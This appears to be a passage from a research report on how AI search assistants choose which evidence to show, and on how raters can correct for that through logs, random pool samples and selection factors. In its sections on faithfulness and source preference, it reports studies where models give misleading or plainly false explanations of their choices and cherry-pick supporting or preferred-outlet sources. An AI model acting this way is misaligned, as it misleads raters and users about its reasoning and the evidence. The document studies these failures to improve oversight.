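| Cut-off scores | Compare the threshold with the logged scores | What earns a passage a high score |
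| Ranking criteria | Test the ranking on known documents | How much each criterion counts |
| Stopping rule | Compare a fixed budget with the log | If the model decides when to stop, whether it stopped because it had found support |
| The model's stated reasons | Change the input and see whether the choice changes | Whether the reasons had any influence |

Even without a calculation, a rater can use the queries to see which way the candidate pool is likely to lean, for example if an AI searched for a treatment's benefits and never for its risks. The log should also include the developer's settings, because a filter can remove one side of a question before the model reads anything. OpenAI, for example, lets developers limit a search to up to 100 websites or block up to 100.

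A laboratory can give its own raters the complete log, but outsiders see only what a company's API returns. OpenAI's API returns a record of each search and of each page the model opened. The search records "usually (but not always)" include the queries. Developers can also request a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. OpenAI requires apps to display the citations, but the longer list is optional, so an app's users may see the number of pages cited (K) without the number consulted (N).

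Google returns Gemini's queries and the pages it cited, but no list of the pages it left out. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the query and the address and title of each result, but encrypts the page content. A rater could visit those pages, though they may have changed since the search. Anthropic explains that in newer versions of the tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before they reach its context. This adds a selection step between retrieving and reading, so the number of results can overstate how much Claude saw.

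Even detailed logs have gaps. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* analyzes traces of ChatGPT's web version, and the queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 runs with GPT-5.3 Instant. ChatGPT's API also merges the results of several queries into one reordered list, according to Chen and Koudas. The list doesn't show which query found which page, so a rater can't trace a cited page back to a query that named a brand.

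### AskTrip, from 292 results to 8 citations

AskTrip answers clinical questions using published medical evidence. In June 2026, its developer, Trip Database, described the "transparency page" that now comes with each answer and shows the steps behind it. The example it gave was a question about the evidence for Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate that removes tissue with a jet of water.

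AskTrip first shows how it interpreted the question and which searches it ran. Some queries were broad, such as "Aquablation vs other treatments for BPH" (benign prostatic hyperplasia, or an enlarged prostate). Others used narrower terms, including "symptom improvement", "efficacy" and "recurrence". A rater can check whether AskTrip interpreted the question correctly and whether it searched only for favorable results. "Symptom improvement" leans towards favorable studies, but "recurrence" could bring up unfavorable ones.

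The page then shows how many documents remained after each step.

| Step | Documents left | What a rater can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Search by four routes | 292 | Little, because the same document can appear several times |
| Remove duplicates | 202 | The size of the candidate pool |
| Score for relevance, with a threshold of 6 out of 10 | 65 | Most of the pool was probably off the topic |
| Prioritize | 26 | Something other than the score also mattered |
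| Extract evidence | 10 | AskTrip used fewer than half of the prioritized documents |
| Cite | 8 | K is 8 |

The relevance scores are the most informative part of this record. Of the 202 documents, 137 scored 5 or less, so a rater shouldn't treat everything AskTrip left out as hidden opposing evidence. Guidelines can pass with a score of 5, so slightly more than 65 documents may have been eligible.

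No cut-off score explains the choice of 26 documents, since 33 scored 9 or 10, and only 11 of those scored 10. AskTrip sorted the 26 into 6 "essential" sources such as guidelines and systematic reviews, 14 "desirable" ones such as clinical trials, and 6 others. The type of study therefore probably played a part, but Trip Database gives no exact rule for choosing the 26 or for narrowing them to 10.

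AskTrip also held 53 results from PubMed, a database of medical research, in reserve in case it needed more evidence. How a rater should interpret this rule depends on what counts as needing more. The rule doesn't favor either side if AskTrip uses the reserve when it has found too few relevant documents, but if it does so when support for its answer looks weak, it is searching until it finds support.

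The counts give a value for K and several candidates for N. The right N is the number of documents available at the first step that favors supporting evidence, because earlier steps that ignore which side a document takes do not bias the sample. Suppose all eight cited documents support a claim, documents support true and false claims at the same rates as in the running example, and AskTrip picks supporting documents whenever it can from some step onwards. A rater who starts out 50% confident in the claim should then believe the following.

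| First step that favors support | Documents available (N) | Belief after eight supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99.6% |
| Citing | 10 | 99.1% |
| Extracting | 26 | 65% |
| Prioritizing | 65 | 50% |

Nothing in Trip Database's account suggests that AskTrip favors one side, but the same page, with every number correct, would fit all four rows. The eight documents are also not independent. Several are systematic reviews, which may summarize the same trials, so removing duplicate documents can still leave duplicate evidence.

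AskTrip left out 18 of the 26 prioritized documents, and the page doesn't show how many of those 18 disagreed with the claim. If none of them supported it, the rater's belief should be 1%, and if half of them did, it should be 99.9%. Students in the Valencia urn experiment needed both the number of draws and the color of the hidden balls, but the page gives only the equivalent of the number of draws.

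AskTrip rates the evidence as "consistent" and its confidence in the answer as "High". These ratings come after the extraction step and describe the evidence for the answer, so they don't replace a count of the documents left out. If an earlier step had removed the opposing documents, the rest would still look consistent. Trip Database presents the ratings as practical signals, not a formal appraisal. A rater could learn more from one extra line giving the number of prioritized documents that support the answer, oppose it or do neither.

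### Why a list of steps is not a likelihood

A description of the steps doesn't give raters the two probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI retrieves ten passages and uses a relevance score to help choose one to show. From a typical description such as "ranked by relevance", raters can't tell whether the score treats both sides equally or favors one.

| How the ranking treats a supporting passage | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing one |
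|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to be shown as any other passage | 2.41 | 71% |
| Equally likely | 2 | 67% |
| Twice as likely | 1.67 | 63% |
| Five times as likely | 1.36 | 58% |
| Always shown if there is one | 1.03 | 51% |

"Ranked by relevance" could honestly describe every row, and the developer may not know which row applies. A question that assumes a claim is true can make passages that agree with the claim look more relevant, because they share more of the question's wording.

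A correct description can also mislead. Google calls its search feature "Grounding with Google Search", so a rater might expect to find Gemini's sources by entering the same queries on Google. When Chen and Koudas tried this, 93% of the pages Gemini had cited were missing from Google's top 50 results.

The selection habits that researchers measure often involve features that nobody would think to describe. In ChatGPT's lists, a page that several search calls returned had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* reports that about 17% of cited pages came with search snippets of at least 500 characters, versus less than 2% of uncited pages. Long snippets may contain more usable evidence. Neither habit necessarily favors one side of a claim, so a rater could learn about both and still not know how to adjust their belief in the claim.

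Preferences for particular publishers or websites are more likely to matter. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, and found that every model favored some websites and avoided others. They then paired items where one met one requirement fewer than the other, and looked at cases where the model chose only one of the two. The worse item won 68% of the time if it came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website. With the websites reversed, it won 2% of the time. (Both figures are medians across models and types of search.)

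When Song and colleagues put a preferred website's name on an item without changing its content, models selected it more often. Test results in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also suggest that models choose news stories largely by which outlets they prefer rather than by content. It would be natural to tell raters that such a system "selected the items that best meet the request", but this description would omit a preference strong enough to reverse the choice. If the preferred outlets tend to take one side of a disputed question, this preference would change the likelihood ratio.

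### Records and reasons

A disclosure can mix a record of a model's actions with text that a model generated, and the two look alike on a screen. For instance, Google's API returns the queries Gemini ran together with a summary of its "thoughts", such as "I need to search for the result of the Euro 2024 final." The generated summary could be wrong even if the record of queries is complete.

Even a complete log doesn't show what caused the AI's choice, as post-rationalized citations illustrate. The model's own account is the only part of a disclosure that directly addresses why the AI chose one passage over another, so it might seem to fill this gap.

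Several recent studies have tested whether such accounts are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what determined the model's choice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge.

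But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. The rate was about 7% for the most capable models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved.

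The same test would suit a selection rule well, although these judgments are not choices of evidence. A rater needs to know whether the AI would still have shown a passage if the passage had supported the other side. A good explanation of a citation should therefore help someone predict what the AI would show from a slightly different pool of passages. An explanation that doesn't improve such predictions gives the rater little reason to change their belief, even if it sounds sensible.

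Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied something closer to the question a rater might ask about an omitted passage. Small open models read short profiles of four or six candidate answers, picked one, and explained what was missing from a candidate they had rejected. About 32% of the specific reasons were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The models gave a reason for 72.5% of questions when asked for one and for 20.8% when not asked, with almost no difference in accuracy. If an interface requires a reason for every omission, the model will probably give one, whether or not it played any part in the choice.

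Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked the model again. In one version of the test, the model switched to the rejected candidate more often than it did after an irrelevant sentence of similar length. With three other models, and with six candidates instead of four, the difference was not statistically significant. The most robust finding was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect when he added it to the rejected candidate than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. So a changed choice doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one. Larger models may do better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also cautions against judging faithfulness from single runs, since a model's answers vary.

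Developers could avoid the problem by using a selection step simple enough that raters can be shown the calculation itself. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, built a predictor of clinical-trial outcomes that adds up the weights of named concepts found in a trial's protocol. Its explanation lists the largest weights with the passages that triggered them, so it cannot differ from the calculation. In tests that deleted the cited passages, these explanations were more faithful than those of language models. The predictor was also 8.8 points more accurate on average than one of the language models working without help. This doesn't show that a simple rule could choose good evidence for open-ended questions, but a system could use one for part of the process, such as deciding which documents pass a threshold.

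### Whether raters still read the evidence

Extra text takes time that a rater could spend on the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people recruited online. Each participant judged eight claims using an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. One group also read an explanation of how the evidence led to the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third group got no explanation, only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

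| What participants saw | Opened all the evidence | Accepted the AI's verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 32% |

Both explanations clearly reduced how much participants read. They had no detectable effect on participants' trust, their confidence, or how often they accepted the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. This is possibly because the explanations quoted the important parts of the documents, so participants who skipped a document missed little. An explanation that quotes selectively could still mislead a rater. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive in this format, especially when the documents are too long or complex to check easily.

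The study also made checking unusually easy. There were only two documents, both on the same screen, and participants had up to five minutes per claim. In the earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues review, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The study had participants choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than judge whether each claim was true or false, so the results don't directly measure how accurate their beliefs were.

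The explanations in this study described what the documents meant, whereas a procedural disclosure describes how the AI found them. Raters can't tell how many passages the AI retrieved or omitted by reading the ones on the screen, so a short note with those numbers could be worth including even if it leaves less time to read the documents. A long account in the model's own words is harder to justify because it takes more time to read, and much of it may repeat what raters could learn by opening the documents.

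Changing only the layout may have little effect on how transparent a system seems. In He and Liu's *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote short essays with an AI research assistant that displayed its sources in one of four ways, from a collapsed list to a sidebar aligned with the text. The layout had no significant effect on perceived transparency or trust. In every layout, people mostly skimmed the source cards and clicked through to the full text less than once per exchange.

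The layout did change how people used the sources. Those with the collapsed list spent an average of 69 seconds reading sources, while those who could preview them by hovering spent 23. When the assistant cited few sources, essays written with the sidebar scored lower for critical thinking than those written with the collapsed list, but their relative scores improved as it cited more. A language model scored the essays, so those results are less certain than the measurements of source use.

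For a page like AskTrip's, these results favor putting two or three numbers next to the answer and the full log behind a link. One number should be how many relevant documents disagreed, because raters who skim will probably not look for it in a nine-step record. Neither user study tested this kind of disclosure. A laboratory could test it by giving raters claims whose truth it already knows, with and without the disclosure, and comparing the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

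## Showing raters passages the AI did not choose

A rater who sees a line such as "26 pages found, 3 cited" knows how many pages the AI left out, but not what they contain. A pool sample lets the rater read some of that text, much like the stand-ins for hidden numbers that corrected people's estimates in Enke's experiment.

### Replacing an unknown rule with a known one

The selection rule for a pool sample is known because software gives every passage in the pool the same chance of being chosen. In the formula for selected evidence, this chance replaces the AI's selection rule. It doesn't depend on the passages' content, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

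Suppose the AI in the running example finds ten passages and shows one that supports the claim. Software then draws five at random from the same ten, and only one of the five supports the claim:

likelihood ratio = (0.6 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.21

A rater who starts at 50% should move to about 18% whatever the selection rule, because the calculation does not use the rule.

If the AI always shows support when it can find some, its own passage adds nothing. Raters already know from the sample that the pool contains a supporting passage, so this AI was certain to show one whether or not the claim was true. A passage from an AI that draws at random might add a little information. A rater who doesn't know the AI's rule can still have accurate beliefs on average by ignoring its passage, since 18% of the claims with this sample result are true.

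| Supporting passages among five random ones | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 4 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% |

If the rater has to call each claim true or false, five random passages lead to the right call 76% of the time, compared with 51% for the AI's single best passage and 84% for all ten. The five most favorable passages would be as useful as all ten, but only to a rater who knows how the AI chose them and from how many. A rater who took five supporting passages at face value would be 97% confident when only 85% confidence is justified. Random passages are much harder to misread, though they are less informative than selected passages are to a rater who understands the selection.

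### Drawing the sample

The search software should save everything the searches return before the model filters or cites any of it. Claude, for example, can filter its results with code, and a pool recorded after that would be incomplete. The software should then split long pages into passages and delete exact duplicates. This will leave near-duplicates, such as rewritten press releases, which make a sample look more decisive than it is.

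Software should also draw the random passages, because a model that picked them would apply its own selection rule again. It should draw them after the model has finished its answer, so that the model can't tailor the answer to the passages the rater will see.

Five passages cover a much larger share of some real pools than of others. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's searches returned an average of 14 pages per prompt, Claude's 17, Grok's 41 and ChatGPT's 43. Five pages would be about a third of DeepSeek's average pool but 12% of ChatGPT's.

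Larger pools also contain more irrelevant material. In AskTrip's example about prostate treatment, only about 65 of 202 documents passed the relevance threshold, so five random documents would include fewer than two relevant ones on average. A rater's estimate can depend heavily on how they treat the irrelevant passages. Suppose the figures of 0.6 and 0.3 apply only to passages on the topic, and off-topic passages are equally common for true and false claims. If three of the four unsupportive passages in the sample are off-topic, the rater should ignore those three and move to 53%. Counting them as evidence against the claim would wrongly give 18%.

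One solution is to draw only from passages above a relevance threshold, but then the relevance score affects which passages raters see, and it might favor one side. Another is to draw more heavily from the top of the list and correct for that afterwards. For example, software could draw three of the ten highest-ranked pages and two of the 16 others. If two of the three high-ranked pages support the claim and neither of the lower-ranked pages does, the raw share is 40%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 10 × ⅔ + 16 × 0 ≈ 6.7 supporting pages out of 26, or 26%.

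Someone must also label each passage as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. Raters can do this themselves, preferably without knowing which passages the AI cited. But they should see where each passage comes from. When Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their evidence documents, participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were.

A separate model could save the rater time by labeling the passages. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5.1 sort excerpts from scientific papers into supporting and contradicting ones, and its labels were largely accurate in a preliminary check. Occasional random errors do little harm. If one label in ten is wrong and the rater knows this, one supporting passage out of five justifies a belief of 22% instead of 18%. Biased errors do far more harm. If the model that wrote the answer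 also labeled the passages, and mislabeled two of the four unsupportive ones as supporting, the rater would reach a belief of 72%.

### Counting the shown passages too

If an AI favors supporting passages, they make up a smaller share of the passages it rejects than of the whole pool. Sampling only from the rejected passages avoids repeating what the rater has already seen, but it makes the pool look less supportive than it is.

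Suppose the AI finds ten passages, five of which support the claim, and shows the rater three of those five. The rater then reads the seven rejected passages and finds two that support the claim. Those seven alone would justify only 20% confidence in the claim, while all ten together justify 66%.

The correction is to add the shown passages back in:

supporting passages in the pool ≈ supporting passages shown + number rejected × share of the rejected sample that supports

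If an AI finds 26 pages and shows raters three that support its claim, 23 rejected pages remain. If two of five pages drawn at random from those 23 also support the claim, the estimated number of supporting pages is 3 + 23 × 0.4 = 12.2. That is 47% of all the pages found, compared with 40% of the rejected sample. Including the shown pages changes the estimate only slightly here because the AI showed so few of the pages it found. It matters more for DeepSeek, which cites about a third of the pages it retrieves.

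### How lawyers test for missed documents

Lawyers have used this kind of sampling for years. In a US lawsuit, each side searches its own files for documents relevant to the other side's requests and must hand them over. The documents that the search did not return and those that reviewers marked as irrelevant make up the *null set*. In an *elusion test*, the searching side reads a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents it missed.

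In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents the search did not return. The defendants offered to discuss further search terms only if the other side reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. That proposal puts the burden on people who have seen only what the search produced and may have no grounds for suspicion. A rater looking at three convincing citations is in the same position.

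*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (Favro, 2023) reports a test from a patent case. Deal Genius, which was searching its own email, read 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro, the court-appointed special master for such disputes, estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the test found only two relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

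The other company, O2COOL, then asked for one more search, which combined two people's names with words from an earlier query. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. The order seems sensible, but the result is only weak evidence against the test, since a perfectly random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time. A targeted search is much better at finding missing documents than a random sample, which can be used to estimate how many there are.

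Samples of about 2,400 documents are customary in this field. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. But two percentage points of Deal Genius's null set is about 13,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. They can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee that the search succeeded.

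ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* says that sampling the null set alone can also overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant too. Gilbert (2018) ordered a protocol that does this in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Each side that used software to rank its documents had to draw 3,000 at random from three groups. The sample sizes in the table come from the order, and the other numbers are invented to show the calculation.

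| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked as relevant | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Reviewers marked as irrelevant | 40,000 | 500 | 10 | 800 |
| Software excluded, nobody read | 200,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 |

Recall is 9,000 / 11,800, or 76%, so the search missed about a quarter of the relevant documents, even though only 1% of the unread documents are relevant. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove one, because the importance and novelty of the missed documents also count.

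Someone who knows the case, normally a lawyer, reads all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone marked it before. The other side then gets a table of the results and copies of any relevant, non-privileged documents that the search missed. A pool sample could copy most of this by mixing shown and rejected passages in one list, having the rater label them, and then revealing which ones the AI cited. The legal protocol still relies on the honesty of the party being tested, because the producing side supplies the expert, but a rater who labels the passages personally avoids that weakness.

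### How many passages are enough

If 5% of the passages in a large pool contradict the answer, the chance that 60 random draws all miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if raters see 60 randomly drawn passages and none contradicts the answer, they can say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the pool does. With fewer draws, that upper limit is higher.

| Random passages, none contrary | Largest contrary share still plausible (95% confidence) |
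|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A rater who reads five passages and finds no disagreement has learned only that opposing passages are probably in the minority. Few searches return as many as 60 pages for one question, so a rater who wanted the certainty of a sample that large would read the whole pool.

Shares also don't measure importance. A notice that a journal has retracted the key study could outweigh the other 25 pages in a pool, but a random sample of five would include it only 19% of the time. If two of the 26 pages are contrary, a sample of five misses both 65% of the time. As in the Deal Genius case, a targeted search is better for finding rare but decisive evidence, such as retractions, failed replications or official corrections. The software could also always include certain types of document, such as systematic reviews, and sample the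 rest.

Reading time also limits how large the sample can be. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 70% of the facts were correct. Participants saw either the full article, three paragraphs that software had retrieved from it, or an AI's explanation.

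| What participants saw | Time per judgment | Correct judgments | Accepted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but participants who saw the explanation caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers. So passages that the answering AI did not pick can save time without making people more trusting. At this pace, five passages would take about a minute and 60 about 11 minutes. However, the software chose the three paragraphs by looking for words shared with the AI's answer, and all of them came from the one article that the answer was about, so they were not a random sample.

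### Whether raters would use the sample

No published study seems to have shown raters passages that an AI retrieved but did not cite, and then measured whether the raters' beliefs became more accurate, though several studies come close.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, told people what an answer had left out. Crowd workers compared two answers to the same question, one designed to be better, and said which they trusted more. They then saw the pair again with an explanation added. One of the three types of explanation concerned coverage. The better answer had a note saying that it covered several aspects of the topic, while the worse one had a note saying that it focused on a single aspect and might miss important points about a named subject.

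Across all three types, people favored the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Of these switches, 19 came with coverage notes, 27 with notes linking statements to sources, and 23 with lists of supporting passages.

These results concern trust, not accuracy, because nobody had to judge whether a claim was true. The notes also made it nearly explicit which answer was better, so people could switch without thinking about the missing material. They saw only the subject of that material, never a passage from it. There were only 21 workers, and the six who completed every task supplied 60% of the judgments. The coverage questions were often matters of opinion, such as which Marvel movie is best, and some participants found extra breadth distracting when it did not address the question.

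Kambhamettu and colleagues gave readers an interface that lists excerpts supporting or contradicting a claim, drawn from all the sources an answer cites, including those cited for other sentences. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, reviewed one claim with this interface and another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. An independent grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. Eight of the rewritten claims included evidence from both sides, and students wrote six of those after using the interface.

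This is the best evidence that people can use contrary passages when they are shown them. But the interface omits everything the AI retrieved and did not cite, and Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits any bias in the choice of sources. The students were also experienced readers of research and had ten minutes per claim.

Seeing both sides does not always improve accuracy overall. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI model they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. One argument per side makes the two answers look equally well supported even when the evidence is lopsided. A random sample would show roughly the right proportions, which might avoid this problem, but nobody has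 tested it.

In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers by researching them online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Raters' searches are also selective, and telling raters to look for the missing evidence themselves is therefore a poor substitute for drawing it at random.

Many people would not read a sample unless they had to. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Citations raised trust even when they were random links from other people's questions. Extra passages in a list of links could likewise make an answer look better supported while nobody reads them. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answering yes-or-no health questions also opened few pages, probably because the snippets in the search results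 often contained an answer. A pool sample should therefore consist of short passages shown next to the claim, and a laboratory can require its raters to label each one before they give a verdict.

### When the pool itself leans

A random sample of the passages the AI retrieved represents only that pool, which may not reflect the evidence as a whole. The rater no longer needs to know the AI's selection rule, but still needs to know how often passages in such a pool support true and false claims, which depends on the AI's queries. Suppose the queries are so one-sided that a passage supports a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.7. If all five sampled passages support the claim, a rater who started at 50% should be 66% confident that it is true. A rater who started at 50% but assumed the usual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would be 97% confident.

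An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that AI agents often search to confirm what they already suspect. The experiment stripped a search index of every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Every model then did worse than with no search at all. The paper calls search in this setting "a confirmation channel for internally generated hypotheses". The result shows more directly that failed searches pull models away from answers they already knew. Under either interpretation, a sample of the pool would mostly contain documents from a search that went wrong.

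The remedy is independent retrieval, a second search that the AI does not control. Software could use fixed templates, and preferably another search engine, to search for the claim, its negation and the bare topic, then draw part of the sample from those results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews with up to five ordinary search results for each of 3,103 medical questions. In the full set of 3,481 questions, 327 overviews cited no sources. Such answers give raters no passages to assess, so a separate search may provide the only evidence available.

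The second pool will contain mostly different pages even if the AI searched fairly, as Chen and Koudas found when they repeated ChatGPT's queries on Google. A rater should therefore compare the share of supporting passages in the two pools, not count missing pages. The comparison needs more than a few passages from each pool. For example, four of five passages from the AI's pool might support the claim, but only two of five from the other pool. If passages in both pools had the same 60% chance of supporting the claim, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time. With 16 of 20 and 8 of 20, it would appear less than 2% of the time.

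Broader retrieval also seems to change beliefs more than a warning does. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches had little effect, whereas search engines and chatbots that returned broader results encouraged them to update. According to Scientific American, participants rated the broader results as useful and relevant as the standard ones. These experiments measured whether beliefs changed, so they leave open whether broader results also make a rater's beliefs more accurate.

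## Summarizing how the AI has chosen evidence across many questions

A pool sample gives raters extra reading on every question. With a behavior summary, someone else reads many past pools and tells raters what the AI tends to show from them. A rater might see one line, such as "This AI shows 15% of the supporting passages it finds and 2.5% of the contrary ones." This is close to what a Bayesian rater needs, and it comes from the AI's actual choices rather than a description of its procedure. But it describes the AI's choices on past questions, not on the new one the rater is judging.

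### From logs to a selection factor

To build a summary, a laboratory saves the candidate pools for many questions and records which passages the AI showed. It labels each passage as supporting a claim, opposing it, or neither, and sets aside the last group.

Suppose 60% of the remaining passages in the pools support the claim, but 90% of the shown passages do. The odds of support are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in the pools and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 among the shown passages. Dividing one by the other gives a *selection factor*:

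selection factor = 9 / 1.5 = 6

The AI is six times as likely to show a supporting passage as a contrary one. In the running example, 60% of passages support a true claim and 30% support a false one. If the pool is large and the AI shows one passage:

P(supporting passage | claim true) = (6 × 0.6) / (6 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.90

P(supporting passage | claim false) = (6 × 0.3) / (6 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.72

A supporting passage from this AI has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, compared with 2 for a random one, so a rater who starts at 50% should move to 56% instead of 67%. A contrary passage from this AI is stronger evidence than a random one, and should lower the same rater's belief to 26% instead of 36%.

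| Selection factor | Shown passages that support, if 60% of the pool does | Likelihood ratio of one supporting passage | Belief after one | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 60% | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.63 | 62% | 81% |
| 6 | 90% | 1.25 | 56% | 66% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.08 | 52% | 56% |

Even a rough estimate can help. With only 100 shown passages, the 95% confidence interval for a factor of 6 runs from about 3 to 12. Across that range, one supporting passage justifies a belief of between 53% and 59%.

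The laboratory should compare the shares within each question before averaging across questions. Suppose the factor is 6 on every question, but half the pools are 90% supportive and the other half are 30% supportive. The pools average 60% supportive and the shown evidence averages 85%, so dividing the odds of these averages gives a factor of only 3.8.

Labeling errors matter less if they affect the pool and the shown passages equally. If a labeler mistakes a third of all contrary passages for supporting ones, the estimated factor falls from 6 to 5.1. If the same errors affect only the shown passages, it rises to 9.3. The labeler should therefore not be the AI or know which passages the AI showed. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 research papers and had six models write replacements, choose what to cite and label each citation's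 purpose. GPT-5.1 labeled 67% of its citations as supporting the cited work or drawing support from it, while a separate model that read the same sentences labeled 41% that way.

Evaluators should also fix the claim before the AI answers. If "supporting" means supporting whatever the AI concluded, an AI that weighs the evidence honestly and then illustrates its conclusion will also have a high factor, even though its conclusion is informative. Pools that mostly oppose the claim can distinguish this AI from one that favors the claim regardless of the evidence. If only 20% of the passages in a pool support the claim, an AI with a constant factor of 6 still shows supporting passages 60% of the time, whereas the honest AI shows mostly contrary ones.

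### Whether an AI's preferences are stable enough to summarize

A summary of the AI's past choices can help only if the AI selects evidence in similar ways on new questions. ChatGPT's citations vary from run to run, but much of that variation comes from changes in the pool of sources it can choose from. Models choose more consistently when researchers control that pool.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 120 real papers about knowledge distillation, a method for training one model to imitate another. Each model wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, it saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The models saw real titles and abstracts with invented author names and shuffled years, but no journals or citation counts.

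A model choosing at random would give 15.6% of its citations to its twelve most-cited papers, but the actual models gave theirs 23.3% to 30.2%. Each model also had between 2 and 20 papers it never cited, although each paper appeared in about 30 panels. When Alemohammad and colleagues split a model's tasks into random halves, its preferences in one half closely matched those in the other (reliability of 0.86 to 0.95). This check can't detect drift, because both halves come from the same period.

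The models also had similar preferences. A single pattern explained 68% to 73% of the variation across their preferences, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models had about 55% of the average model's excess concentration. A rater who asks a second company's AI to choose evidence therefore doesn't get an independent check.

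The preferences mostly depended on what the papers were about. The models favored work on core methods over applications such as 3D object detection. Rewording the titles and abstracts without changing their meaning barely affected GPT-5 mini's choices, and content accounted for about 90% of the variation in how often it cited each paper. Another 5% came from the invented author details, mainly the surnames. A statistical model given only titles and abstracts partly predicted preferences for papers it had not seen (correlation 0.47), so a summary can also help predict preferences for new documents.

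Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks between them and showed no detectable shared preference. One expert did 41 of these, so this is weak evidence about experts in general, but it suggests that raters shouldn't expect an AI to choose as a specialist would.

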